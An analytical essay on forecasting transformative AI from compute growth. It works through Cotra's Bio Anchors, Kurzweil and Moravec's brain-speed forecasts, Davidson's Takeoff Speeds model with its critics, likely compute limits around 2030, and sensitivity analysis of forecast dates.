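| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 11.0 | 19.7 | 10.7 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 14.5 | 26.1 | 14.1 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 17.5 | 31.5 | 17.0 |

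The lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion, but their dates are 23 years apart at the slower rate and less than 13 at the faster one. Effective compute had passed the lifetime figure by 2025, according to the rough conversion given earlier for Grok 4.

The growth rate also determines how quickly probability accumulates. Cotra's distribution covers about 22 orders of magnitude. If the probability were spread evenly, each order of magnitude would hold about 4.5%. Developers would then cover 4.7% of the distribution a year with 10.7-fold annual growth, and 2.5% with 3.6-fold growth. The actual distribution peaks in the middle, so the yearly chance would rise as developers approached the peak and fall afterwards.

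### Comparing the growth rate with the requirement

At a given growth rate, each additional order of magnitude in the compute requirement adds the same number of years to the wait. Faster growth shortens the whole wait proportionally, so it saves more years when more orders of magnitude remain.

If compute must grow by twelve orders of magnitude, raising its growth rate from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold a year cuts the wait from 21.6 years to 11.7. To cut another ten years at the faster rate, a forecaster would have to lower the compute requirement by about ten of those twelve orders of magnitude.

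Few arguments about the brain would produce changes that large. Even a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s, which changes Cotra's requirement by 1.8 orders of magnitude, moves the forecast date by only 1.7 years at the faster rate and 3.2 years at the slower one.

The comparison is more even at the slower growth rate, where lowering the requirement by 5.5 orders of magnitude saves as many years as switching to the faster rate. Halving the gap in orders of magnitude halves the wait, and so does doubling the orders gained per year. The switch from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold growth raises the yearly gain from 0.56 orders to 1.03, or by 85%. A forecaster can be just as wrong about the requirement, since 5.5 orders is well within the thirteen that separate Cotra's anchors.

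The growth rate also matters less as the gap closes. After Grok 4, about 5.9 orders of magnitude remained to the middle of Cotra's distribution, so the choice between the two rates moves the date by five years instead of ten. With three orders left, it would move the date by two and a half years. A tenfold error in the requirement still shifts the date by about a year at the faster rate, however small the gap. Uncertainty about the requirement therefore matters more today, relative to uncertainty about growth, than it did for Cotra in 2020.

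### Does horizon length matter across twelve orders?

Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten argued in 2026 that Cotra's choice between horizon lengths made little difference to her forecast. The forecast involves crossing twelve orders of magnitude, he wrote, so the difference between the horizon anchors "doesn't register much on that level". He contrasted this choice with algorithmic progress, whose effects compound every year.

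A horizon of a year instead of a second raises the compute requirement by 7.5 orders of magnitude. Covering that increase takes 7 years at 10.7-fold annual growth and 13.5 years at 3.6-fold annual growth. The increase is more than 60% of a twelve-order gap, so it is large on the logarithmic scale that Alexander has in mind.

His comparison with algorithmic progress does not support his argument much either. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's data give 200%. Replacing the yearly factor of 1.3 with 3.0 raises the growth in effective compute from 3.6-fold to about 8.3-fold a year. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude then takes 8.5 fewer years, about the same as the difference between the shortest and longest horizons.

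Alexander is more convincing when he points out that the high and low anchors cancel out. The medium-horizon anchor is about 3.5 orders of magnitude from the median of either neighbouring horizon anchor. If a forecaster starts from it and one of the neighbours is right, the date is off by about 3.4 years at the faster rate and 6.3 at the slower one. These errors are moderate because the forecaster started in the middle.

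The earlier examples for horizons of a second and a year need 6.5 × 10³⁰ and 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP, which differ by a factor of about 30 million. They give dates of 2027 and 2034 with 10.7-fold annual growth, or 2033 and about 2047 with 3.6-fold annual growth. Even the seven-year gap matters to someone making plans, since less than eight years passed between AlexNet in September 2012 and GPT-3 in May 2020. A government that needs five years to pass a law and build an agency to enforce it would already be late for 2027, but it could wait until the 2040s to start preparing for 2047.

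### Earlier versions by Kurzweil and Moravec

Forecasters converted orders of magnitude into years long before Bio Anchors. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who writes about the future of technology, and Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, asked when an affordable computer would run as fast as a human brain. They used the same arithmetic, but they compared speeds in operations per second instead of estimating the total compute needed for training.

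In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. He acknowledged that other estimates were higher or lower, but argued that even differences of orders of magnitude "only shift the prediction by a relatively small number of years". Elsewhere in the essay he equated a factor of 100 with about six years, though he was referring to a more efficient way of doing the calculations.

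Kurzweil published the formula behind his projection, so his claim about errors is easy to check. If the brain is 100 times faster than he estimated, the date moves from about 2023 to about 2030. If it is 100 times slower, the date moves to about 2018. His claim therefore holds for errors of two orders of magnitude. An underestimate of twelve orders would delay the date by 30 years, even with the accelerating growth he assumed.

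His claim also depends on when he was writing. By his account, the computing power a dollar buys doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every year by 2001. A hundredfold increase takes between six and seven doublings, so at the earlier pace it would have taken about 20 years.

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina. Computer vision programs needed about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to detect edges and motion as well as a human retina does. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, which suggested 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, for the whole brain. Computer performance was doubling every year, and Moravec expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s.

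Several readers thought Moravec's figure was too low. Anders Sandberg counted signals between groups of neurons and arrived at 10¹⁰ MIPS, a hundred times as high. Paul Hughes argued that if structures inside neurons also compute, the estimate should rise by at least two orders of magnitude. Moravec defended his estimate by arguing that the retina's performance already includes whatever happens inside its cells. He could also have answered that a factor of 100 delays the forecast date by less than seven years when performance doubles every year.

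Moravec converted an increase in computing power into years in an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) asked whether AI would progress faster if a few researchers received supercomputers and everyone else lost their jobs. Moravec replied that giving all the equipment to 1% of the sites would increase each one's computing power a hundredfold, "about a seven year advantage".

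In a small model of Moravec's, a workstation starts at 100 MIPS, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. Closing this gap of six orders of magnitude takes 20 years. If a laboratory dismisses seven-eighths of its researchers and spends the money on hardware, each remaining researcher has eight times as much computing power. Eight is three doublings, so the machines are fast enough in year 17.

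Moravec's forecasts show how a rising requirement can leave a date unchanged. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that his estimate of the brain's speed was 10¹² operations per second in the early 1970s, 10¹³ in the mid-1980s and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s. In the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to reach the required speed by about 2020 or 2030. A decade later he had raised the required speed tenfold and lowered the assumed price to $1,000, so the computing power needed per dollar rose by two orders of magnitude. But computing costs had started to fall faster, so he still expected the machine by about 2030.

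The date had moved much more between the 1970s and the 1980s, mainly because Moravec assumed a much smaller budget. In 1974 he thought that an Apollo-scale project could reach brain speed in about ten years for a few billion dollars. Cutting the budget to $10,000 adds more than five orders of magnitude to the gap, and his higher estimate of the brain's speed adds one. He had found that the cost of transistors fell a hundredfold every decade, or one order of magnitude every five years. At that pace, six and a half orders take 32 years, which moves the date from 1984 to about 2016. His revised forecast was only slightly later.

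Assuming faster growth in computing shortens a forecast. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) estimated that the computers used for AI were about a million times too slow and that the gap could close in ten years. A thousand small computers, costing a million dollars in total, would supply three of the six orders of magnitude immediately, and cheaper hardware would supply the other three. The price of an electronic switch had fallen tenfold every five years, and at that rate the remaining three would have taken fifteen years. Moravec's forecast was shorter because he expected mass production to make computing a hundred times cheaper in the first five years alone.

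### What the formula assumes

The formula uses one growth rate for the whole wait. To cross twelve orders of magnitude at 10.7-fold annual growth, developers would have to sustain the growth in both training compute and algorithmic efficiency for more than eleven years. By then, training runs would be about three million times larger than GPT-3's, and algorithms several hundred thousand times more efficient. If growth changes along the way, the correct rate is the average over the whole wait, which a forecaster cannot know without first knowing how long the wait will be.

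The growth rate also has to describe the compute that AI developers use. According to Moravec, general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to individual AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS, because AI laboratories bought cheaper machines as prices fell and gave them to more people. A forecaster in 1960 who applied the computer industry's growth rate to AI would have predicted that the compute available to each program would grow by five orders of magnitude over those 30 years, when it hardly grew.

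The other assumption is that compute is what holds AI back. Hanson pointed out that Moravec's evidence came from fields such as chess and speech recognition, which many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed to need a lot of computing power. They had often chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew, and faster hardware might do little for those. Moravec believed that compute limited the pace of progress under the conditions of the time, but he conceded that if a few researchers suddenly received an enormous amount of it, "other bottlenecks would come to the fore".

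His model of the shrinking laboratory has the same weakness. The machines are fast enough in year 17 only because the model leaves out how many experiments the researchers must run. Moravec doubted that ten people with supercomputers could do enough trial and error. Hanson replied that a complete model would need to include how many trials AI requires and how quickly a given number of researchers and machines can run them.

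Kurzweil likewise called enough hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level ability. The V100 chip that OpenAI used for iGPT-L has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s, slightly above Moravec's figure for the brain, although his figure is in instructions, which are not quite the same unit as floating-point operations. That speed did not give anyone a machine with human abilities. Cotra's estimates avoid part of this problem because they account for training, but they still assume that researchers will find a way to use the compute within a few years of being able to afford it. If developers could afford the training in 2031 but nobody worked out how to do it until 2040, lowering the requirement by five orders of magnitude would not bring the date forward.

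## What happens when compute growth speeds up or slows down

If AI systems take over part of AI research, growth in effective compute could speed up, and the last orders of magnitude would pass much faster than the first. Growth could also slow around 2030 if developers run short of money, electricity, chips or data. The forecast dates for different compute requirements tend to be closer together when growth is faster and further apart when it is slower.

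### How the Takeoff Speeds model works

Tom Davidson developed the Takeoff Speeds model for Open Philanthropy to forecast AGI. He counts AI as able to perform a task only if companies could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year.

The model has two compute requirements as inputs. By default, AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value in 2020, takes 10³² FLOP. The ratio between them, called the effective FLOP gap, is 10,000 in this case.

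Davidson chose four orders of magnitude for the gap after weighing several kinds of weak evidence. He guessed that crossing it might take two more improvements as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which would be about five orders. Among people, a 10% bigger brain goes with about five extra IQ points, and extending that relationship gives a gap of about two orders. If short-horizon training is enough for the first 20% of tasks but the rest need long horizons, the gap is more than five orders. He considers anything from one to eight plausible.

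The simulation moves forward in small steps. At each step it calculates the effective compute of the largest training run:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

This figure determines the share of tasks that AI can perform. If there are enough chips to run the AI, it takes over those tasks, including some in software and hardware research. This speeds up research and economic growth, which gives developers better algorithms, cheaper computing and more money. The next training run is larger, and AI takes over more tasks. Spending on AI also grows faster once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, because investors "wake up" at that point.

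Davidson uses a model of automation from growth economics to calculate how much AI helps. Suppose AI takes over half the tasks in research. People can concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of each, so output at least doubles. AI can also do far more of its half than people did, but the tasks that only people can do then hold everything up. Davidson's best guess is that output could rise at most eightfold. More generally, if AI does a share x of the tasks, output rises by a factor between

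1 / (1 − x) and 1 / (1 − x)³.

Automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by 1.25 to 1.95, and automating 75% multiplies it by 4 to 64. The full model adds further bottlenecks, such as laboratory equipment in hardware research and compute for experiments in software research.

Diminishing returns work against this acceleration. Davidson uses a semi-endogenous growth model, in which progress depends on research effort and each improvement makes the next one harder to find. He estimated from past data that doubling cumulative spending on hardware research produces about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, and that doubling cumulative spending on software research produces about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. A laboratory with a constant budget therefore progresses more and more slowly, because each doubling of its total spending takes longer than the last. Research effort has to keep growing to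 hold the pace steady, and has to grow faster to raise it.

With Davidson's best-guess inputs and no automation, crossing the gap of four orders of magnitude takes about 12 years. Automation cuts this to about five. Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with randomly varied inputs. The median crossing time was about three years, but it was less than ten months in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12 years in another tenth.

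### Why the last orders of magnitude pass faster

In Davidson's simulations, the pace also changes as full automation approaches. The table gives median doubling times, and the last column converts them into orders of magnitude.

| Years before AI can automate all cognitive tasks | Doubling time of FLOP per dollar (years) | Doubling time of software efficiency (years) | Orders of magnitude gained per year from both (arithmetic) |
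|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |

Ten years before full automation, better hardware and software take about five years to increase effective compute tenfold, compared with about five months one year before it. These figures are approximate because Davidson calculated the median for each quantity separately. They also exclude growth in spending.

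Almost all of the acceleration comes in the two years around full automation. In a 2025 rerun of the model with updated inputs, the effective compute of the largest models grows by about ten orders of magnitude in that period. But about three-quarters of this growth happens in the year after full automation, which is too late to bring AGI forward, so the figure is more relevant to how quickly AI might surpass people than to when it will match them.

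### How much feedback draws the dates together

Davidson compared his best-guess dates with those from Bio Anchors for three compute requirements:

| Requirement for AGI (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Effective FLOP gap (orders of magnitude) | Bio Anchors | Takeoff Speeds model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 3 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ | 4 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ | 6 | 2062 | 2050 |

Raising the compute requirement by six orders of magnitude delays the forecast date by 19 years in Bio Anchors and by 12 years in Davidson's model, a difference of seven years. However, Davidson lists the gap between the two models' dates at 10³⁹ FLOP as eight years, although the dates he gives are twelve years apart. If eight is correct, the delay is only three years shorter in his model.

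Some of the narrowing occurs because Davidson widened the gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AGI when raising the compute requirement for AGI. Across the table, the AGI requirement rises by six orders of magnitude, while the requirement for AI that can do 20% of tasks rises by only three, from 10³⁰ to 10³³. Half of the added orders of magnitude are therefore covered while AI is already speeding up research.

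If feedback started four orders of magnitude short of AGI in every row, and growth were otherwise steady, it would save the same number of years each time and leave the dates as far apart as before. So feedback mostly brings dates closer together when forecasters agree about when AI will start to speed up research but disagree about how much further it then has to go to reach AGI. It narrows the gap much less when they disagree about when AI will become useful to researchers.

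Feedback also moves the whole forecast earlier. Using the same distribution of requirements as Bio Anchors, Davidson got a median date of 2043 for AGI instead of 2053. His best-guess dates are earlier than Cotra's, and he attributes about six years of the difference to help from AI systems that fall short of AGI and about two years to faster growth in spending.

In GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, investment depends on the returns that AI brings. Davidson instead specifies in advance how fast investment grows before and after investors recognize AI's potential, and he has acknowledged that leaving out companies' incentives is a significant weakness. Greenblatt, in *GATE review*, thought that GATE showed better than earlier models how money earned from automation pays for more chip factories. Golub, also in *GATE review*, praised GATE's distinction between better hardware, which improves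 only newly installed chips, and better software, which improves every chip already running. If new chips are twice as efficient and replace a third of the stock in a year, average efficiency rises by a third, whereas doubling software efficiency doubles the output of the whole stock. Feedback through hardware should therefore be slower than feedback through software.

### Objections to Davidson's model

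The effective FLOP gap drew the sharpest criticism. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, one of Davidson's reviewers argued that the gap should measure the difference between the easiest and hardest tasks for AI, so much of the evidence used to estimate it, such as the compute needed to go from a beginner to a champion at Go, reveals little about it. The reviewer also thought that the more relevant evidence, such as the comparison of brain sizes, gave only lower bounds, and that Davidson should therefore have used the largest of them instead of something like an average, which would make the gap wider. For a fixed AGI requirement, a wider gap means that the transition is slower but AGI arrives earlier, because AI starts helping with research sooner.

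Another critic found a problem in the model's code, which calculates the compute needed for the easiest tasks from the gap between the requirements for 20% of tasks and for AGI. If a forecaster raises the AGI requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP and leaves the 20% requirement unchanged, the requirement for 5% of tasks falls by about an order of magnitude. Rapid growth in AI investment then begins about two and a half years earlier in the model, even though the forecaster has only become more pessimistic about the hardest tasks. Davidson replied that if tasks bunch together above 20%, they are likely to bunch together below it too. That seems plausible as a rule of thumb, but it is a substantial assumption to build into the model.

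The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* also objected to multiplying software by hardware, because this assumes that a better algorithm is worth the same factor at every scale. In one set of experiments, the advantage of transformers over LSTMs, an older design for language models, grew as researchers used more compute. If the trend continued from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP, the advantage would grow another 150-fold. Three such advances would add more than six orders of magnitude, or about six years of growth at 10.7-fold a year. This estimate extrapolates a comparison of two designs across twelve orders of magnitude, so it is better evidence that the multiplication could be wrong than of the size of the error.

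In *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)*, Kannegieter gave five reasons to expect later dates. He argued, among other things, that training data could get worse, that 2020-era models cannot reason abstractly no matter how much compute they get, that automation would raise GDP less than Davidson assumed, and that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would set chip production back by 20 months.

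Kannegieter's remaining argument was that research done in parallel duplicates much more work than Davidson assumes. Davidson raises research input to the power 0.7 before adding it to the running total, so doubling the effort in a given year produces about 1.6 times as much progress. With a power of 0.1, doubling the effort produces only 7% more progress, and the best-guess date for full automation moves from 2040 to 2045.

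Davidson replied that some of the weaknesses in AI reasoning that Kannegieter raised become much less severe with scale, though he agreed that AI might need new algorithms, for example for memory. He called his own GDP assumptions "aggressive and unrealistic" but thought the share of GDP going into AI mattered far more than the total. On duplicated work, he pointed out that the average researcher gets worse as a field expands, while additional copies of an AI are as good as the first. Developers could also run fewer copies at higher speed. Another reader observed that if AI did the coding that takes up half of a project, the same researchers would work twice as fast with no more duplication.

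Those replies answer the parallel-work objection fairly well. They answer the objection about reasoning less well, because the model treats every algorithmic advance as a reduction in the compute needed and so cannot represent a delay caused by a missing idea.

### How strong the feedback is

Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, makes rough guesses about how much AI would speed up research once it could automate 20% of tasks in the wider economy. The guesses are a factor of 1.3 if AI also does 20% of the cognitive work in AI research, and 1.8 if it does 40%.

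A constant speed-up of that size would have a modest effect on forecast dates. If only algorithmic research sped up, running 1.3 times as fast, algorithms would improve about 4.2-fold a year (3¹·³) instead of threefold, and effective compute would grow about 15-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude would then take 10.2 years instead of 11.7. If the research ran 1.8 times as fast, it would take 8.5 years.

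The steep acceleration at the end of Davidson's simulations requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner. If AI does all the software research on a fixed number of chips, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. Successive doublings then come faster if each doubling of cumulative research produces more than one doubling of efficiency, and slower if it produces less than one. Davidson's estimate of 1.25 is only slightly above one, and it depends on software spending data that he calls shaky. Duplicated work or a shortage of computing for experiments could reduce that figure to one or less. He nevertheless thought it more likely than not that software alone could sustain the acceleration once AGI existed.

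Cunningham and colleagues found in September 2026 that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration. This is compatible with AI already making researchers much more productive, and with the Takeoff Speeds model, in which the pace hardly changes until a few years before full automation. But it means a forecaster should not yet assume that the remaining orders of magnitude will pass faster than recent ones did.

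### Limits on compute around 2030

Davidson's model also includes a slowdown, because the largest training run grows partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, and that share can rise only so far. In 2023 he thought it could still rise by three to four orders of magnitude, but that only one or two would be left by 2030. In his version without automation, effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, then by about 0.4 once the share stops rising. Cotra expected spending to slow more sharply, growing by 3% a year after the largest run cost about $200 billion.

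Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concludes that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will probably be possible by 2030. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4, and developers would reach it in late 2029 if training compute grew fourfold a year. Epoch AI expects electricity to be the first obstacle, followed by chip manufacturing capacity.

Communication delays also limit the size of training runs. Training steps must happen one after another, and each takes some minimum time, so beyond a certain point adding chips no longer speeds up training. Epoch AI estimates that this would cap runs on current types of hardware at 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP, only one to three orders of magnitude above its figure for 2030. Larger runs would require faster connections, different network layouts, or processing more data in parallel at each step.

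These figures measure only physical compute. If algorithms improve threefold a year from 2020 to 2030, they add another 4.8 orders of magnitude, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would do as much as about 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The physical limits could therefore start to matter while developers are still about one order of magnitude short of the middle of Cotra's distribution.

If past trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts of power, according to an Epoch AI paper covered in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. That is nearly twice the capacity of all US AI data centres, which Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* puts at about 5 gigawatts. AI companies currently divide their power about equally between training, experiments and running finished models. Devoting all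 of it to training would triple the power available for training, a one-time gain of half an order of magnitude.

The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, while training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. At those rates, the largest run's share of new computing power doubles every year. If that share is now between 1% and 10%, it would reach 100% in three to seven years. After that, training compute could grow only as fast as the supply of chips, unless runs lasted longer. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, effective compute would then grow 7.5-fold a year.

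Data is harder to forecast. Kannegieter cites a 2022 estimate by Villalobos and colleagues that developers might run out of high-quality text by 2026 and of lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050. Villalobos and colleagues assumed no major improvement in how efficiently models use data, an assumption they called unrealistic. Davidson thought AI-generated text might eventually be better for training than random internet text.

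Compute growth will not necessarily slow by 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that compute, investment, data and energy can all keep growing until then. It identifies investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible causes of an earlier slowdown, and automated research as the most credible cause of faster growth.

The philosopher Toby Ord expects AI progress to slow earlier, predicting "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026). His argument concerns what developers get for their compute more than how much of it they will have. He finds that most recent gains in reasoning come from using much more compute each time a model answers, which gets expensive quickly because running costs rise with every use. He also finds that reinforcement learning improves models far less per unit of compute than earlier methods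 did, and it works mainly for abilities that developers can check automatically. Ord still expects some gains from new data centres and better engineering.

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that effective compute would still grow rapidly even if AI investment stopped rising as a share of GDP. Algorithms would still improve threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, so effective compute would grow tenfold every 1.6 years. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude would take about 19 years at that pace, compared with less than 12 at 10.7-fold annual growth. This assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate, which may be optimistic because a shortage of compute would limit the experiments researchers use to test them.

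### An example with two speeds

Suppose effective compute starts at 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and grows 10.7-fold a year until 2030. It then grows only 2.5-fold a year, the rate that yearly gains of 1.4-fold in hardware and 1.8-fold in algorithms would produce if spending stayed constant. The table compares this slowdown with steady growth and with a jump to 100-fold yearly growth, which Davidson thinks possible while AI takes over the last 80% of tasks.

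| Compute requirement (FLOP) | 10.7× a year throughout | 2.5× a year after 2030 | 100× a year after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁹ | 2026 | 2026 | 2026 |
| 10³⁵ | 2032 | 2034 | 2031 |
| 10⁴¹ | 2037 | 2049 | 2034 |
| Years between first and last date | 12 | 23 | 8 |

By 2030, effective compute reaches about 2 × 10³³ FLOP in all three cases. The slowdown doesn't change the date when requirements below that level are met. It delays meeting a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP by less than three years, and a requirement of 10⁴¹ FLOP by twelve years.

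The dates in the last column are too early for high requirements, because they assume that acceleration happens in 2030 whatever the requirement is. In Davidson's model, AI speeds up research substantially only once developers are within a few orders of magnitude of the requirement. If AGI needs 10⁴¹ FLOP, developers would still be almost eight orders of magnitude short in 2030, so compute growth would slow down before the acceleration began.

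The following dates combine his estimates with the slowdown. If the gap is four orders of magnitude and automated research makes growth 2.5 times as fast (in orders of magnitude per year) while developers cross it, then with a requirement of 10⁴¹ they start crossing in 2039 and finish in 2043, instead of 2049 without the faster growth. With a requirement of 10³⁵, they start in 2027, before the slowdown, and finish in 2029 instead of 2034. Automated research saves five or six years in each case, but the finish dates are still 14 years apart, compared with 15 without it.

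A slowdown in compute growth also concentrates probability in the years before it and leaves a long tail afterwards. If the probability is spread evenly over Cotra's 22 orders of magnitude of possible compute requirements, developers cover 4.7% of it each year until 2030 and 1.8% each year after that. They cover 47% during the 2020s and need another 26 years to cover the next 47%. Cotra's actual distribution has a peak, which would move some of the probability into the early 2030s, but the tail would remain.

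Davidson's simulations have a similar tail even with feedback included. They give a 10% chance that AI can automate all cognitive tasks by 2029, a 50% chance by 2043, and less than a 90% chance by the end of the century. When he used a distribution of requirements with a median of 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶, the 10% date moved less than three years earlier and the 50% date ten years earlier, but the 80% date moved from 2070 to 2044.

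The forecast date also depends on when growth slows. In the two-speed example, a slowdown that starts one year earlier delays the date for 10³⁵ FLOP by about 1.6 years, so a slowdown in 2027 would move that date from 2034 to 2039.

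## Testing which assumption moves the date most

If compute growth slows in 2027 instead of 2030, the date for a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP moves by five years. Forecasters measure this with sensitivity analysis, in which they change a model's inputs and see how far the result moves. They can change one input at a time, switch to a set of optimistic or pessimistic inputs, or have a computer draw every input at random thousands of times. The three methods can give different answers about which assumption matters most.

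### Three tests on one example

Suppose effective compute has to grow by 12 orders of magnitude, give or take 3, and grows by 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, give or take 0.25. That growth range, about 3.5-fold to 11-fold a year, covers both the rate Cotra expected and the rate in Epoch AI's data. The number of years until transformative AI is then the total growth needed divided by the growth per year, both in orders of magnitude.

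| Case | Gap (orders of magnitude) | Growth (orders a year) | Wait in years (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 12 | 0.80 | 15.0 |
| Smaller gap | 9 | 0.80 | 11.3 |
| Larger gap | 15 | 0.80 | 18.8 |
| Faster growth | 12 | 1.05 | 11.4 |
| Slower growth | 12 | 0.55 | 21.8 |
| Smaller gap and faster growth | 9 | 1.05 | 8.6 |
| Larger gap and slower growth | 15 | 0.55 | 27.3 |

Changing one input at a time shows that growth moves the date most, over a range of 10.4 years compared with 7.5 for the gap. But this ranking comes from the ranges the forecaster chose, which vary growth by 31% (0.25 either side of 0.8) and the gap by only 25% (3 either side of 12). The formula itself hardly favours either input, since a 10% larger gap lengthens the wait by 10% and 10% slower growth lengthens it by 11%.

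This method also misses how inputs combine. Slower growth adds 6.8 years to the wait if the gap is 12 orders of magnitude and 8.5 years if it is 15. The effect of one input also depends on the others in Davidson's Takeoff Speeds model. Kannegieter accepted that the five-year delay he attributed to duplicated research would be smaller with aggressive inputs, because full automation would then arrive much sooner.

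The same change to an assumption can move the date earlier or later, depending on what the forecaster holds constant. If the compute requirement for AGI is fixed, narrowing Davidson's effective FLOP gap delays AGI, because AI starts helping with research later. If the estimate of today's AI abilities is fixed instead, a narrower gap brings AGI forward, because reaching it takes less additional effective compute.

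Scenarios, shown in the last two rows of the table, do capture combinations, but they are less likely than they look. If the two inputs are independent and follow bell curves, each has about a 16% chance of being at least as bad as in the pessimistic scenario, while the chance that both are is only 2.5%. A scenario also can't show which input moved the date most, but it is the better test when the inputs are correlated. For example, someone who thinks deep learning is running into limits will probably expect both a higher compute requirement and slower algorithmic progress.

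With random draws, the computer picks a gap and a growth rate, divides one by the other, and repeats. The forecaster can then work out how much of the spread in dates each input causes. For small uncertainties there is a shortcut, called a first-order approximation because it treats the wait as changing in a straight line with each input. If G is the gap, g is the growth rate and σ is the standard deviation of each quantity, then

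(σ of wait ÷ wait)² ≈ (σ of G ÷ G)² + (σ of g ÷ g)².

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.25² + 0.3125², or 0.063 + 0.098. Growth therefore causes about 61% of the variance, and the standard deviation of the wait is 6 years.

Growth's 61% share of the variance depends as much on the forecaster's uncertainty as on AI itself. If the gap is 12 ± 4 orders of magnitude, growth's share falls to 47%, and at ± 5 it falls to 36%. Cotra's anchors, with the weights and spreads she gave them, have a standard deviation of roughly four orders, so someone who accepts her distribution should regard the gap and growth as about equally important. The shares also change as the gap shrinks over time, and with six orders left and the same uncertainties as in the original example, growth accounts for only 28% of the variance.

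The shortcut is least reliable when growth is slow. A growth rate of 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, two standard deviations below the centre, gives a wait of 40 years, which is much further from the central 15 years than a linear estimate would be. The shortcut also assumes that the inputs are independent. If low compute requirements tend to go with fast growth (a correlation of −0.5), the standard deviation rises from 6 years to 7.3, and the variance can no longer be divided cleanly between the two inputs.

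### Cotra's scenarios

Cotra used the second method. In Part 4 of Bio Anchors, she gave a best guess, along with the most conservative and most aggressive views she considered plausible.

| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of TAI by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Chance of TAI by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median date | about 2090 | about 2050 | about 2040 |

Cotra's spreadsheet puts the best-guess median at 2053, which she rounded to 2050. She attached no probability to the range from 2040 to 2090, so it is not a confidence interval. She described the figures for 2036 as a very broad range that "could potentially be defensible".

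A higher compute requirement alone is very unlikely to produce the conservative median. In Davidson's comparison of the two models, raising the requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP delays the Bio Anchors date from 2050 to 2062, or four years for each order of magnitude. At that rate, even the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP gives a date of about 2070. The conservative median is 20 years later, which almost certainly also requires slower growth in the supply of compute, through some mix of hardware prices, algorithms and spending.

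The earlier median is also only ten years from the best guess, while the later one is about forty years from it. The gap is uneven because the calculation divides by a growth rate, so slowing growth by a given amount adds more years than speeding it up by the same amount saves. Cotra's expectation that spending would level off increases the difference, because a late date falls in the years when growth is slowest.

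The forecast looks much more sensitive to its assumptions for near dates than for distant ones. Between the conservative and aggressive scenarios, the chance of TAI by 2100 rises by half, while the chance by 2036 rises more than twentyfold. Bio Anchors was therefore much less useful for deciding whether to prepare for TAI within 15 years than for judging whether it will come this century.

### Keeping only the middle anchor

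Dropping five of the six anchors in Bio Anchors and keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would barely change the median date. That anchor has a median requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, and the median of the whole distribution is near 10³⁵. The difference is half an order of magnitude, which takes six months to cover at 10.7-fold annual growth and eleven months at 3.6-fold.

Cotra's weights on either side of the medium-horizon anchor are equal, at 35% each, so removing both leaves the middle where it was.

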